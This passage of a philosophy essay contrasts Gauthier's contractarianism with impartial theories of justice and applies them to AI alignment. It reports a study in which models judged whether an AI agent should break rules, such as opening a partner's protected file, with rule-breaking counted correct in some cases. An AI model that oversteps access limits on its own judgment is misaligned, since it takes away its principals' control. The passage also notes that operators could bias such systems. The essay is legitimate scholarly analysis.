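Cook observes that when a contract theory conflicts with a deep moral conviction, we must doubt one or the other. Critics can treat the valley case as a refutation and reject the first premise, because they are more certain that the company wrongs the residents than that justice is a bargain.

The example of the nurses makes this response especially persuasive. A reader might suppose that people with severe disabilities fall outside justice because of something about them, but a nurse who becomes dispensable has the same needs, abilities and plans as before, and she has kept all her agreements. The only difference is that a machine can now do her work for less. It is hard to believe that the price of computing could determine whether robbing her is unjust.

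The company might not accept any theory that condemns it, but this does not count against such a theory. Allen Buchanan thinks it is too much to require that principles of justice be acceptable even to those who gain most from injustice.

Gauthier chose to doubt the conviction instead. A defender of his choice can point out that our belief in universal claims developed among people who needed one another. If states extended rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, we may have mistaken a product of mutual need for a truth that holds without it. The defender can add that a duty must give whoever has it a reason to act, so it seems pointless to tell the company it has a duty if nothing it wants gives it a reason to comply. Accepting the first premise could also make people safer, because they will bargain for guarantees now. People who think their rights are secure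 whatever happens may give up the votes and ownership that protect them.

Barry could give the same practical advice, since people may have rights and still need power to defend them. The history of a conviction also does not show that it is false, since mutual need may have led people to notice claims that others already had. But the point about reasons is harder to settle. The company has no duty to people who are useless to it if a duty must serve the aims of whoever bears it. Otherwise, the company can wrong them even when it has no self-interested reason to spare them.

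### What an impartial standard adds

By Barry's test, the residents can reasonably reject a rule that lets the company dry up their fields because they are weak. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a researcher at DeepMind, draws on Rawls to argue that principles of justice apply to AI systems that shape major institutions, such as those that determine who gets welfare payments, housing or loans. Organisations that use these systems must offer a justification that people with different moral beliefs could accept, and cannot appeal only to private goals. Inequalities must also work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. So if the company ran the valley's welfare system, it could not justify cutting off payments by citing only its profits.

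Gabriel also explains why Rawls thought consent to each transaction was not enough. If nobody corrected the combined effects of many free exchanges, some people could become so poor that they had to accept whatever the rich and powerful offered. People whose work had lost its value would be in this position, even if nobody had robbed or deceived them.

An impartial theory therefore condemns the exclusion whether or not the residents can contribute, but this condemnation does not prevent it. Other people can pass laws against it or refuse to work for the company, as long as the company cannot ignore the law and still needs workers.

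If machines will hold much of the power, engineers could try to build an impartial standard into them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. A system would simulate a negotiation in unusual, high-stakes cases and follow a rule in routine ones to save computation. The researchers call this contractualism, but they describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join because each expects to gain, which is closer to contractarianism.

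Researchers tested four language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a research partner's protected file when nobody could reach him. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone and do little harm, so the researchers counted breaking it as the correct answer. The models did badly on these cases when they followed rules, but got nearly every case right when they simulated a negotiation, which used the most computing.

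The instructions for the simulation begin with "List everyone who is involved in the situation." The model must then assume that all of them can take part, even if the story says they are absent. The simulation therefore includes people who cannot speak for themselves, but it gives no reason why self-interested bargainers would admit them.

Levine and colleagues suggest that the ideal agreement is the one with the largest product when all the affected parties' gains from cooperating are multiplied together. The result therefore depends heavily on who is on the list of affected parties. Ana and Ben, the two bakers, have a surplus of £60 to share. If satisfaction rises in step with money and only they are on the list, the product is largest when each gets £30. If Clara, who is too ill to bake, is also on the list, the product is largest when each of the three gets £20, and giving her nothing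 would make it zero. Ana and Ben could earn just as much without her, so Gauthier's bargainers would leave her off the list.

Levine and colleagues take contractualism as their ideal, so they reasonably start by including everyone. But the inclusion comes from their instructions, not from the bargaining, and whoever controls such a system can rewrite the instructions. The company that wants the valley's water could tell its AI to list only the shareholders.
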